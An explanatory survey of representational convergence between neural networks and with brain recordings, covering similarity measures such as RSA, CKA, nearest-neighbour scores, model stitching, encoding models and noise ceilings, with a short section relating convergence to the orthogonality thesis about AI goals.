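# Representational convergence across neural networks and with human brain activity

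## Representations, goals and the question that joins them

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to develop similar internal activity in response to the same inputs. Researchers have reported it among networks that classify images, among networks that process text, and between image and text networks. Activity inside an image network also partly predicts what electrodes record from the brain of a monkey looking at the same pictures. These findings are also used in an argument about how future AI systems will behave, which is that if capable systems come to categorize the world as people do, they may also come to pursue human-like goals.

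### Activations, representations and kernels

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations loosely modelled on nerve cells. The idea dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts. Units in modern networks usually have a graded output instead. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable strengths called weights, and outputs a number called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next, so the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) writes a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task, but no engineer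 specifies the activations between input and output.

When a network processes a picture of a dog, the activations of one layer's units, listed in order, form a vector that is the layer's representation of the dog. Real layers often have thousands of units, but in a simplified layer with three, a dog might give (4, 1, 0), a wolf (3, 2, 0) and a car (0, 1, 4). The third unit responds only to the car, so it might be a feature, meaning a unit that responds to one recognisable property of the input. These examples don't show whether that property is wheels, metal, straight edges or something else. Often a feature is not a single unit but a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many units. The linear representation hypothesis is that meaningful features generally take this form, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) draws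 on it to compare networks by directions instead of positions.

A second network might have the same units in reverse order. Its dog would be (0, 1, 4), its wolf (0, 2, 3) and its car (4, 1, 0). A number-by-number comparison would wrongly match the second network's car with the first network's dog. Unit 1 in one network has no particular connection with unit 1 in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of units.

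Researchers usually get around this by comparing relations between inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines the kernel of a representation as the function that takes any two inputs and gives the inner product of their vectors. The inner product is the sum of the vectors' unit-by-unit products, which for dog and wolf is 4×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 14. Repeating the calculation for every pair of inputs fills a table.

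| | dog | wolf | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| wolf | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| car | 1 | 2 | 17 |

The second network, with its units reversed, has the same table. In both, the dog is close to the wolf and far from the car. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this kind of comparison as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

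### What electrodes and scanners record

Researchers obtain representations from brains in the same way, using recordings in place of activations. An electrode beside a nerve cell picks up the cell's electrical spikes, and the firing rate serves as the activation. The signal is direct and fast, but it covers very few cells. Keiji Tanaka, in an abstract for *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*, describes recording from one or two cells at a time in two monkeys, for several months, to get the responses of 674 cells to 1,084 pictures. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but it detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity. The response peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. Scans typically divide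 the brain into blocks several millimetres across, called voxels, each of which pools the signal from a great many cells. The signal also mainly reflects the input to groups of neurons rather than their firing, according to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*. A vector of voxel responses is therefore a much coarser measurement than a vector of activations.

Tanaka's cells were in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual system that carries object identity. Pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns there, much as dog and wolf do in the toy table. This similarity could reflect what the pictured things are or just how they look, since dogs and wolves also look alike. A kernel can't show which, because it gives only the distances between patterns. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* (Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues,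 2013) compared the two explanations in monkey IT and found that shape accounted for the structure better than meaning did.

### Four things two systems can share

Claims that two systems "represent the world alike" conflate at least four kinds of similarity. Two systems share outputs when they give the same answers to the same inputs. They share information when an observer could work out the same things about the input from either system's activations. They share geometry when their kernels match. And they share a mechanism when corresponding parts carry out the same steps from input to output.

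Two systems can produce the same outputs while relying on different information. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a pale patch at the bottom of the frame, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Its labels match those of a person who looks at the animal, as long as the photographs keep to the training pattern. Eight of ten test pictures did, and more than a third of the people who saw its labels for those ten trusted it before seeing any explanation of how it worked. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains more generally that a task requires only the information relevant to it, so two models can perform equally well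 while discarding different information. More demanding tasks leave less to discard. In the limiting case, where each representation preserves the whole input, both support the same answers to every question about that input.

Representations can carry the same information and still differ in geometry. If the second unit's activations in the toy layer are multiplied by ten and the next layer divides them by ten, the information and the outputs are unchanged, but the kernel entry for wolf and car jumps from 2 to 200, close to the 212 for wolf and dog. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the geometry can vary in two-layer networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the weight table W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation and W₂ turns that into the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹,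 for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch or shear the hidden representation almost arbitrarily. For a network that places items in a hierarchy, the paper gives weights that make the hidden representations, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. The network still performs the task perfectly, but its kernel shows no trace of the hierarchy.

Braun and colleagues give a reason why training might not produce representations like the elephant. Among all the weights that solve the task, those with the smallest total size allow only one kernel, which the training data determine. Requiring a network to keep working when its weights change slightly at random also removes most of the freedom to vary the kernel, but requiring it only to withstand noisy inputs does not. The elephant example therefore shows what is possible, but not how much of that freedom real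 networks use.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted data keep all the information, and the computation runs correctly, but the patterns are designed to look meaningless. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and trained networks favour plainer formats. The paper's milder example is probably more useful. A small network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and did both without error on new data. In its last hidden layer, the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variation in activations and the hard one for around 5 percent. A kernel computed from that layer would mostly reflect the easy property, though the network relies on both.

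The remaining case is similar geometry without a shared mechanism. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of 20 networks to read handwritten digits. One group trained normally, while the other had an extra term in its training objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in a single digit. Both groups were about 98.5 percent accurate and scored 0.976 on a standard measure for comparing kernels, but their units were organised differently. Units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits in varying degrees, whereas the specialised networks had more selective units and more separate pathways for each digit. The specialised networks also did somewhat worse on heavily blurred images (28 percent correct against 32). The difference in organisation did not show up in the kernels. Whether it amounts to two mechanisms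 or two layouts of one mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms.

The four kinds are not strictly ordered, because geometry can match on a given set of pictures even when the information does not. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) added one pixel to each training picture, at a position that depended on the category, and trained a network that came to rely on the pixel alone. They chose the positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in a normally trained network. On pictures with the pixel, the two networks' geometries matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. On pictures without the pixel, the match fell sharply and the pixel network's accuracy was close to chance. A similar network that relied on a small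 added patch matched recordings from macaque IT cortex as well as a normally trained one did.

Mechanism is the hardest of the four to establish, even in tiny networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle. The researchers concluded that networks with this same starting geometry used different algorithms, with some adding the two angles and others averaging the two points and reading the answer from the slice of the disc where the midpoint fell. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined such networks, including two trained models that Zhong's group had released. They found the same disc in both kinds and argue that both use the same algorithm.

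### The orthogonality thesis

Here, a system's goal is what its own choices are directed at bringing about. The best-known claim about how goals relate to ability is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A highly intelligent agent could therefore aim to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to fill the universe with paperclips.

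Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but he does not think the thesis depends on Hume being right. It could be true even if there were moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an agent might be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand those facts.

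The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones a given method of building AI will tend to produce, and Bostrom himself adds that a possible combination of intelligence and goal need not be easy to build. He also discusses copying a human brain into software as one way human motives might carry over to an AI. Convergence suggests another way. If training leads every sufficiently capable system to represent the world in much the same way, as the platonic representation hypothesis proposes, and if that way resembles the human one, these systems would have concepts close to the human concepts of a dog and a car, and perhaps of a promise or an injury. If their goals form from the concepts they already have, people would recognise what those goals are about. The orthogonality thesis could then be a poor guide to the minds that training produces, even if it is true of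 all possible minds.

One objection is that "paperclip" is a human concept too, so a system could have human concepts and still pursue a goal that people don't share. It could also have a concept of what people value without pursuing it. The evidence for convergence is largely about the geometry of representations, whereas a goal depends on how a system uses its representations to make choices. Still, the goals a system can form presumably depend somehow on the concepts available to it, and it would be surprising if sharing people's representations of the world made no difference to those goals. Would systems that came to represent the world as people do also come to want what people want?

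## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Whether an AI system represents the world as people do depends partly on how similarity is measured. Researchers show two systems the same n inputs and record each system's responses in a table, with a row for every input and a column for every unit. They then compute a single similarity score from the two tables, X and Y. Every measure ignores some differences between the tables. Some, such as the order of the units, obviously shouldn't count, but others are harder to judge. The score that two systems get when they have nothing in common also matters, and for some popular measures it is far from zero.

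### Comparing distances and kernels

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares the distances between inputs in one system's representation with those in another's. The researcher chooses a measure of distance, computes it for every pair of the n inputs in each system, and ranks each system's n(n−1)/2 distances from smallest to largest. The score is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 if the distances have the same order in both systems and −1 if the order is reversed.

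In the toy network with a dog at (4, 1, 0), a wolf at (3, 2, 0) and a car at (0, 1, 4), the straight-line distances are 1.4 for dog and wolf, 5.1 for wolf and car, and 5.7 for dog and car. Reversing the order of the units changes none of these distances, so the two toy networks have an RSA score of 1. Multiplying the second unit by ten leaves the information in the layer intact but changes the distances to 10.0, 11.2 and 5.7. The dog is now closer to the car than to the wolf, and the RSA score against the original is −0.5. When RSA uses straight-line distances, rotations of the whole space, uniform rescaling and other changes that preserve the order of the distances do not change the score, but stretching a single unit can change it.

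A high RSA score doesn't show what produces the distances, which is why the one-pixel network of Dujmović and colleagues could match an ordinary one. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that RSA also leaves open both the choice of distance and the statistic that compares the two lists. The score is also coarse when there are few inputs. With m distances, it can only change in steps of 12/(m(m²−1)), which is 0.5 for the three toy items and about 0.012 for five items. When that paper compared models on five categories, four models had exactly the same score.

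Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, skips the ranking and compares kernels directly. After subtracting each unit's average from its column, the researcher computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. Multiplying the two centred kernels cell by cell, adding up the products and dividing by the size of each kernel gives the same number. It runs from 0 to 1. Like RSA, it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling but not the stretching of single units, and the stretched toy layer scores 0.45 against the original. The two measures are close relatives: RSA becomes formally equivalent to CKA once it includes a centring step, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*.

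Because of the squaring, CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. A direction with ten times the variance of another has about a hundred times the weight. In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, the easy property accounted for roughly ten times as much variance as the hard one. If each property took up one direction, two such networks could represent the hard property completely differently with hardly any effect on their CKA.

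This is one reason some researchers prefer the Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) altered artificial datasets step by step to make them more similar to electrode recordings from monkeys. High Procrustes similarity implied high CKA, but not the reverse. However, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a near-perfect CKA does guarantee a good Procrustes match.

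### Comparing neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for the platonic representation hypothesis, drops distances altogether and keeps only the question of which inputs are close to which. For each input i, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y. The score is the average share of names that appear on both lists:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

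An example with five items is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each of two networks has a single unit, so its representations are points on a line, and k = 2.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
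| car | 10 | 10 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 0.5 |
| bus | 12 | 9 | car, cat | car, wolf | 0.5 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. With k = 1 it drops to 0.4, because only the car and the bus have the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the cat in B, and the nearest neighbours of the wolf and the cat also differ between the networks. Both networks separate animals from vehicles (coarse structure), but they differ in which animals they place closest together (fine structure). The score at k = 2 does not detect this difference, because each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals in both networks.

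The score changes only when the neighbour lists change. Moving both of A's vehicles a thousand units further away, for example, would not affect it. Two representations can therefore have a high score even if their overall layouts are very different.

The score also depends on how many inputs there are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the example of a photograph of a car with a caption. In a small collection, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may belong to the same item only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, an image network's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language network's may be a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they count as a mismatch. The researchers compared a collection of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with one of a million. The average cosine similarity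 between a picture and its nearest neighbour, measured with the image network DINOv2, was 0.80 in the small collection and 0.91 in the large one. Comparing ten neighbours therefore tests for much finer agreement in the large collection than in the small one. When k covers the whole collection, the score is 1 for any two networks.

### What unrelated networks score

If the neighbour lists in the two networks are unrelated, each input on one list has a probability of k/(n−1) of being on the other, which is also the expected score. In the five-item example, this chance score is 0.5 at k = 2, so the score of 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

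Linear CKA, by contrast, rises with the width of the networks even when they are unrelated, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. Width is the number of units d in a layer. Suppose that X and Y contain only independent random noise, with a variance of 1 in every unit. The numerator of CKA depends on the covariances between X's units and Y's units. With infinitely many inputs, every covariance would be zero, but with n inputs each one differs slightly from zero, and its expected square is 1/(n−1). There are d² covariances, so the expected sum of their squares is d²/(n−1), or about d²/n.

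In the denominator are the covariances of X's units with each other, and the same for Y. Each of these tables has d entries on its diagonal, all close to 1, and about d² entries off it, with squares of about 1/n. The squares in each table add up to about d + d²/n. Taking the square root for X and for Y and multiplying the two gives d + d²/n again. The expected score is then roughly

(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

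With n = 1,024, two unrelated layers score about 0.2 if each has 256 units and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. Gröger and colleagues give the leading term, d/n, which is accurate for narrow layers. For wide layers, the second term in the denominator keeps the score below 1.

This happens because random points in a space with very many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so a centred kernel has large, similar entries on its diagonal and little elsewhere. Any two such kernels look alike, whatever the inputs were. This effect also inflates the score when two networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which half of each network's variance comes from a shared signal, so the CKA should be 0.25. They prove that the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

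The formula applies to noise that spreads evenly over all directions. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes a layer's effective width smaller than its number of units, so the value for a real layer with 4,096 units may differ from 0.8. The problem still matters in practice, especially for brain recordings, which typically cover few stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA becomes unreliable when units outnumber inputs, and recommends a version that subtracts the bias.

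Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers scatter around an average μ, and the chance that any one score exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes the width of the scatter. The chance that at least one of M scores exceeds μ by t is then at most M times this bound. The resulting bound only becomes small once t is larger than σ√(2 log M), so the expected maximum can exceed μ by an amount that grows with √(log M). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but that number still increases with depth. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found clearly higher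 maximum scores for 128-layer networks than for two-layer networks.

Some brain studies overlook the fact that a model with more layers has more chances of a high score. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* takes the layer with the largest absolute RSA value in each scanning session, and describes this procedure as capturing alignment independently of a model's depth. The procedure removes the need to know the right layer beforehand, but it doesn't correct for the number of layers. How much this matters in that study depends on how much chance scores vary compared with the real differences between models.

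Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs. If the reported number is the best of many layer pairs, compute that maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first network's response to a dog might be paired with the second network's response to a bus. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the second network.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including the search for the best layer pair.
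4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times.
5. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in order and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold τ. If the networks are unrelated, the real score has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it.
6. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative.

Shuffling removes only the link between the two networks' responses to the same input, and preserves each network's width, depth and spread of points. Suppose a wide pair has a raw CKA of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81, while a narrow pair has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.21. The calibrated scores are 0.21 and 0.37, so the narrow pair scores as more similar. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because taking the maximum still inflates the scores of deep networks.

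The procedure assumes that any pairing of inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Frames from the same video or photographs from the same series violate this assumption, so the shuffles need to keep such groups together. A positive calibrated score also shows only that the networks have something in common, which could be as little as both separating animals from vehicles. The correction still matters for the platonic representation hypothesis, because it removed most of the reported growth in CKA with model size but left the growth in neighbour agreement.

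### Joining one network to another

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed in 2015, tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher connects the early layers of network A (the sender) to the late layers of network B (the receiver) through a simple map, usually a linear one, and trains only that map. If the joined network is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own, the two networks count as compatible at the layer where they are joined.

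The stitching test ignores any difference that the map can undo and anything in the sender's representation that the receiver doesn't use. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on a stitched network's error from the alignment of the two networks' kernels, so well-aligned kernels should make stitching easy. Researchers usually want to infer the reverse, that representations are similar because stitching succeeds, but that inference is much weaker.

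In *Model Stitching*, an early warning about the method, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the map between the layers was finding a different representation that happened to work, rather than recovering the one the receiving network normally gets.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks known to rely on different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, and joined a network that had learned to recognise only colours to one that had learned to recognise only digits. The combination was more accurate than the digit network alone. The colour network might have passed on some information about the digits' shapes, so they repeated the test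 with plain patches of colour. A network trained on greyscale digits, which was 99.0 percent accurate on its own task, sorted the patches with 100 percent accuracy when placed after the colour network's early layers.

Stitching can work even when the sender is not a network. Smith and colleagues generated ten random vectors, one for each class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and successfully stitched these into the digit network. In a similar test on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was below 5 percent at the two earliest points but between 97 and 100 percent from the third block of layers on. The same network's accuracy on photographs was 76 percent. In another test, the early layers of the ImageNet network fed the last layer of a network for recognising birdsong. The combination sorted ten classes of photographs with 88 percent accuracy,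 while the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong was 78 percent.

Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds in these cases because the sender's representations form tight clusters. The map then only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to some class, whatever the cluster's members have in common. Adding more noise to the random clusters made them overlap and lowered the accuracy, as this explanation predicts. The strangest tests used a map trained on a different task from the receiver's, which is not how researchers normally use stitching. But the first colour experiment did follow the normal procedure, and its results gave no sign that the two networks relied on different things.

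A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues couldn't stitch a network trained on photographs with altered textures into the ordinary ImageNet network, and their best result was 49 percent. The two representations may be incompatible, the training may not have found a good map between them, or the network trained on altered photographs may be worse at its task.

One remedy is to train the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same input, rather than to get the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained to get the right answer produce activations unlike any that normally occur in the receiver, and can even make a layer score as more similar to a different layer than to itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that two other ways of training the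 map also have the problem Smith and colleagues described, and proposed testing compatibility in both directions.

### Predicting brain responses

For comparisons with brains, the most common tool is the linear encoding model. It predicts the response of each recording site, such as a voxel or an electrode, as a weighted sum of a network's activations. Researchers fit the weights on some of the stimuli and then correlate the predictions with the recorded responses to the others. The brain score is this correlation divided by the noise ceiling, averaged over the m recording sites:

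brain score = (1/m) Σᵢ corr(predicted response, recorded response)ᵢ / ceilingᵢ.

An encoding model is sensitive to fewer differences between representations than RSA or CKA. Rotating the network's activations or stretching some of them barely changes the score, because the weights can compensate. Activations that don't help predict brain activity get small weights, so they have little effect on the score either. The comparison is also one-way. According to The Transmitter, a network may predict brain recordings well even when the recordings don't predict the network, so some researchers also run the regression in reverse.

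Because the fit is so flexible, a network can score well by carrying information that only correlates with the brain's responses to the chosen stimuli. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined which visual features allow networks to predict monkey IT cortex, and concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case where the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. This is a problem when the score is meant to identify the network that works most like a brain. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) observes that it may not matter for building a brain–computer interface, where accurate prediction is useful whatever the mechanism.

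Similarity scores can also be too low. Networks often store more features than they have units by using each unit for several features, which researchers call superposition. Suppose that a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and a unit in another responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones. Their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks contain the feature. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different random starting points. For features that both networks had learned, hardly any unit in one had a counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders sharply improved the match for the two larger network sizes, but not for the smallest. Linear regression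 is less affected because it can combine units, but its scores also rose when the researchers used the separated features to predict human brain scans.

An encoding model can be too flexible or too strict, depending on which mapping it allows. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's brain to another's.

### Noise ceilings

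The same brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, and the recording equipment adds noise of its own, so not even a perfect model could predict every response. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any model could reach. If a response consists of a repeatable signal with variance S and independent noise with variance N, and researchers average it over r repetitions, the ceiling is

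√(S / (S + N/r)).

If the noise variance in a measured brain response is four times the signal variance, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is 0.45 for a single presentation of each stimulus and 0.89 for the average of 16. A correlation of 0.4 would be close to the maximum in the first case and less than half of it in the second.

The signal and the noise are not known separately, so researchers estimate the ceiling. One method splits the repetitions into two halves, averages each half and correlates the averages. If that correlation is c, the estimated ceiling is √(2c/(1+c)), which is 0.82 for c = 0.5. Without the square root, the result is 0.67, which is a limit on the share of variance a model can explain. Researchers often confuse this kind of limit with a limit on the correlation, according to *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz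 and colleagues, 2026). Another method estimates the noise from the variance between repetitions and subtracts it. When the repetitions come from different people, researchers may instead correlate each person's response with the average of the others, or train a regression to predict each person's response from the others' responses.

Maier and colleagues worked out what five such methods measure, and checked the results on simulated recordings with a known ceiling. The first two methods are accurate for long recordings if one person's brain responds to each repetition with the same underlying signal and the noise level is about the same each time. If the repetitions come from different people, all five methods tend to give estimates that are too low, because people's brains mix the same underlying signals in different proportions at a given site. The methods count a person's departure from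 the group as noise, but an encoding model fitted to that person can predict it. This error shrinks for the first two methods as the number of people grows, but it doesn't disappear for the correlation with the average of the others, however many people take part.

A ceiling that is too low makes brain scores too high. This may explain why studies that use the regression method, which extrapolates to an unlimited number of people, frequently report models scoring above the ceiling. The ceiling can also be estimated too high, because noise shared across repetitions is mistaken for signal.

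The size of these errors in existing studies is less clear. Maier and colleagues also applied the methods to real recordings, including scans of 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock*, and the estimates changed with the number of repetitions much as they had in the simulations. But the true ceilings of real brains are unknown, and simulations with quite different ceilings can produce the same estimates. When only a lower limit on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting the brain score as a range. For example, a model with a raw correlation of 0.3 and a ceiling of at least 0.5 would have a brain score between 0.3 and 0.6.

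*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the noise ceiling as the benchmark with the similarity between different individuals' brains. To reach the noise ceiling, a model must predict everything repeatable about a particular brain, including its quirks. A model of brains in general arguably only has to resemble each brain as closely as other brains do.

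### How much the choice of measure matters

Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, scored a collection of networks against brain data using several similarity measures. *Contravariance Theory* reports that, across networks, the correlation between scores was 0.73 for linear regression and RSA, 0.67 for linear regression and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. These correlations are substantial, but even the highest means that one measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The choice of measure can therefore change which network appears to match the brain best, as Gröger and colleagues note.

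Trends across networks can also differ between measures. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that regression-based brain scores rose with networks' accuracy on ImageNet and then levelled off in earlier work, whereas more complex models matched human brain activity less well in an RSA study. The studies also differed in other ways, so the measure may not be the only cause.

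*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* applied RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to the same 27 representations, with the same inputs and the same reference, and all three ranked them in much the same order. The paper argues that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. However, much of the agreement came from the large gap between trained models and simple controls, and CKA ranked several trained models higher or lower than the other two measures did. Almost any reasonable measure should detect large differences, but questions about convergence are often about smaller ones, such as whether a larger network is slightly closer to the brain than a smaller one. *Only Brains Align with Brains* found that a broad range of vision models all appeared equally well aligned with the brain under a standard regional comparison.

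One could also judge a similarity measure by how well it tracks whether networks behave alike. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared measures this way in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. Linear CKA and Procrustes did best, while linear prediction, the usual basis for brain scores, did only modestly well.

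## The same features in separately trained networks

A similarity score compares two layers with a single number, so it doesn't show which features they share. Universality is the more specific claim that the same features appear in separately trained networks, and it can hold at three levels. Single units might match, so that a unit responding to dog faces in one network has a counterpart in another. Networks might instead share directions, or subspaces (all the mixtures of a given set of directions), even though their individual units don't match. Or they might share whole algorithms, with matching features feeding into one another in matching ways.

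### From convergent learning to Rosetta Neurons

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early test of whether single units in separately trained networks learn the same features. The researchers trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. They then correlated each unit's activations in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another, and paired the units in two ways. The first method gave each unit its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The second used each partner only once and maximised the total correlation.

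In the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Many units had near-perfect counterparts, and others had none. Some units also had much lower correlations when they couldn't share a partner. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five. Both would represent faces equally well, but the sixth unit would have no partner. They concluded that networks learn common subspaces but not the same individual units within them.

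One of the three central claims of *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, is universality, the idea that similar features form in different networks. The essay is about circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out part of a computation. As evidence for universality, it points to curve detectors found in several image networks. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for matching units across networks with different architectures and training tasks, including some that generate images instead of classifying them. They found units that responded to the same parts of the same pictures. Finding some shared units in a search like this does not show that most units are shared.

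### Why matching units can miss shared features

Units in two networks can correlate weakly even if the networks have learned the same features, because one unit can represent several features at once, which is called superposition. Superposition is possible because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few photographs contain both a cat and a car, so one unit can respond to either, as long as other units distinguish them.

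Two networks may group the same features differently. Suppose one network has a unit for cats and cars and another for dogs and buses, while a second network has a unit for cars and dogs and another for buses and trees. If the features vary independently and each unit weights its two features equally, no unit in one network has a correlation above 0.5 with any unit in the other. Longon and colleagues use a similar example and prove that two networks with the same features will match perfectly if the features are sparse enough and a method separates them exactly. Separating the features also raised the scores in deep layers of real image networks, but the reliability of any such result depends on the separation method.

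### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activation vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + b,

where d₁ to d_F are the directions in a learned dictionary, b is a constant vector and nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. An encoder works out the z's from h, and a decoder adds up the directions. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the k largest z's and sets the rest to zero. Researchers treat each entry in the dictionary as a candidate feature of the network.

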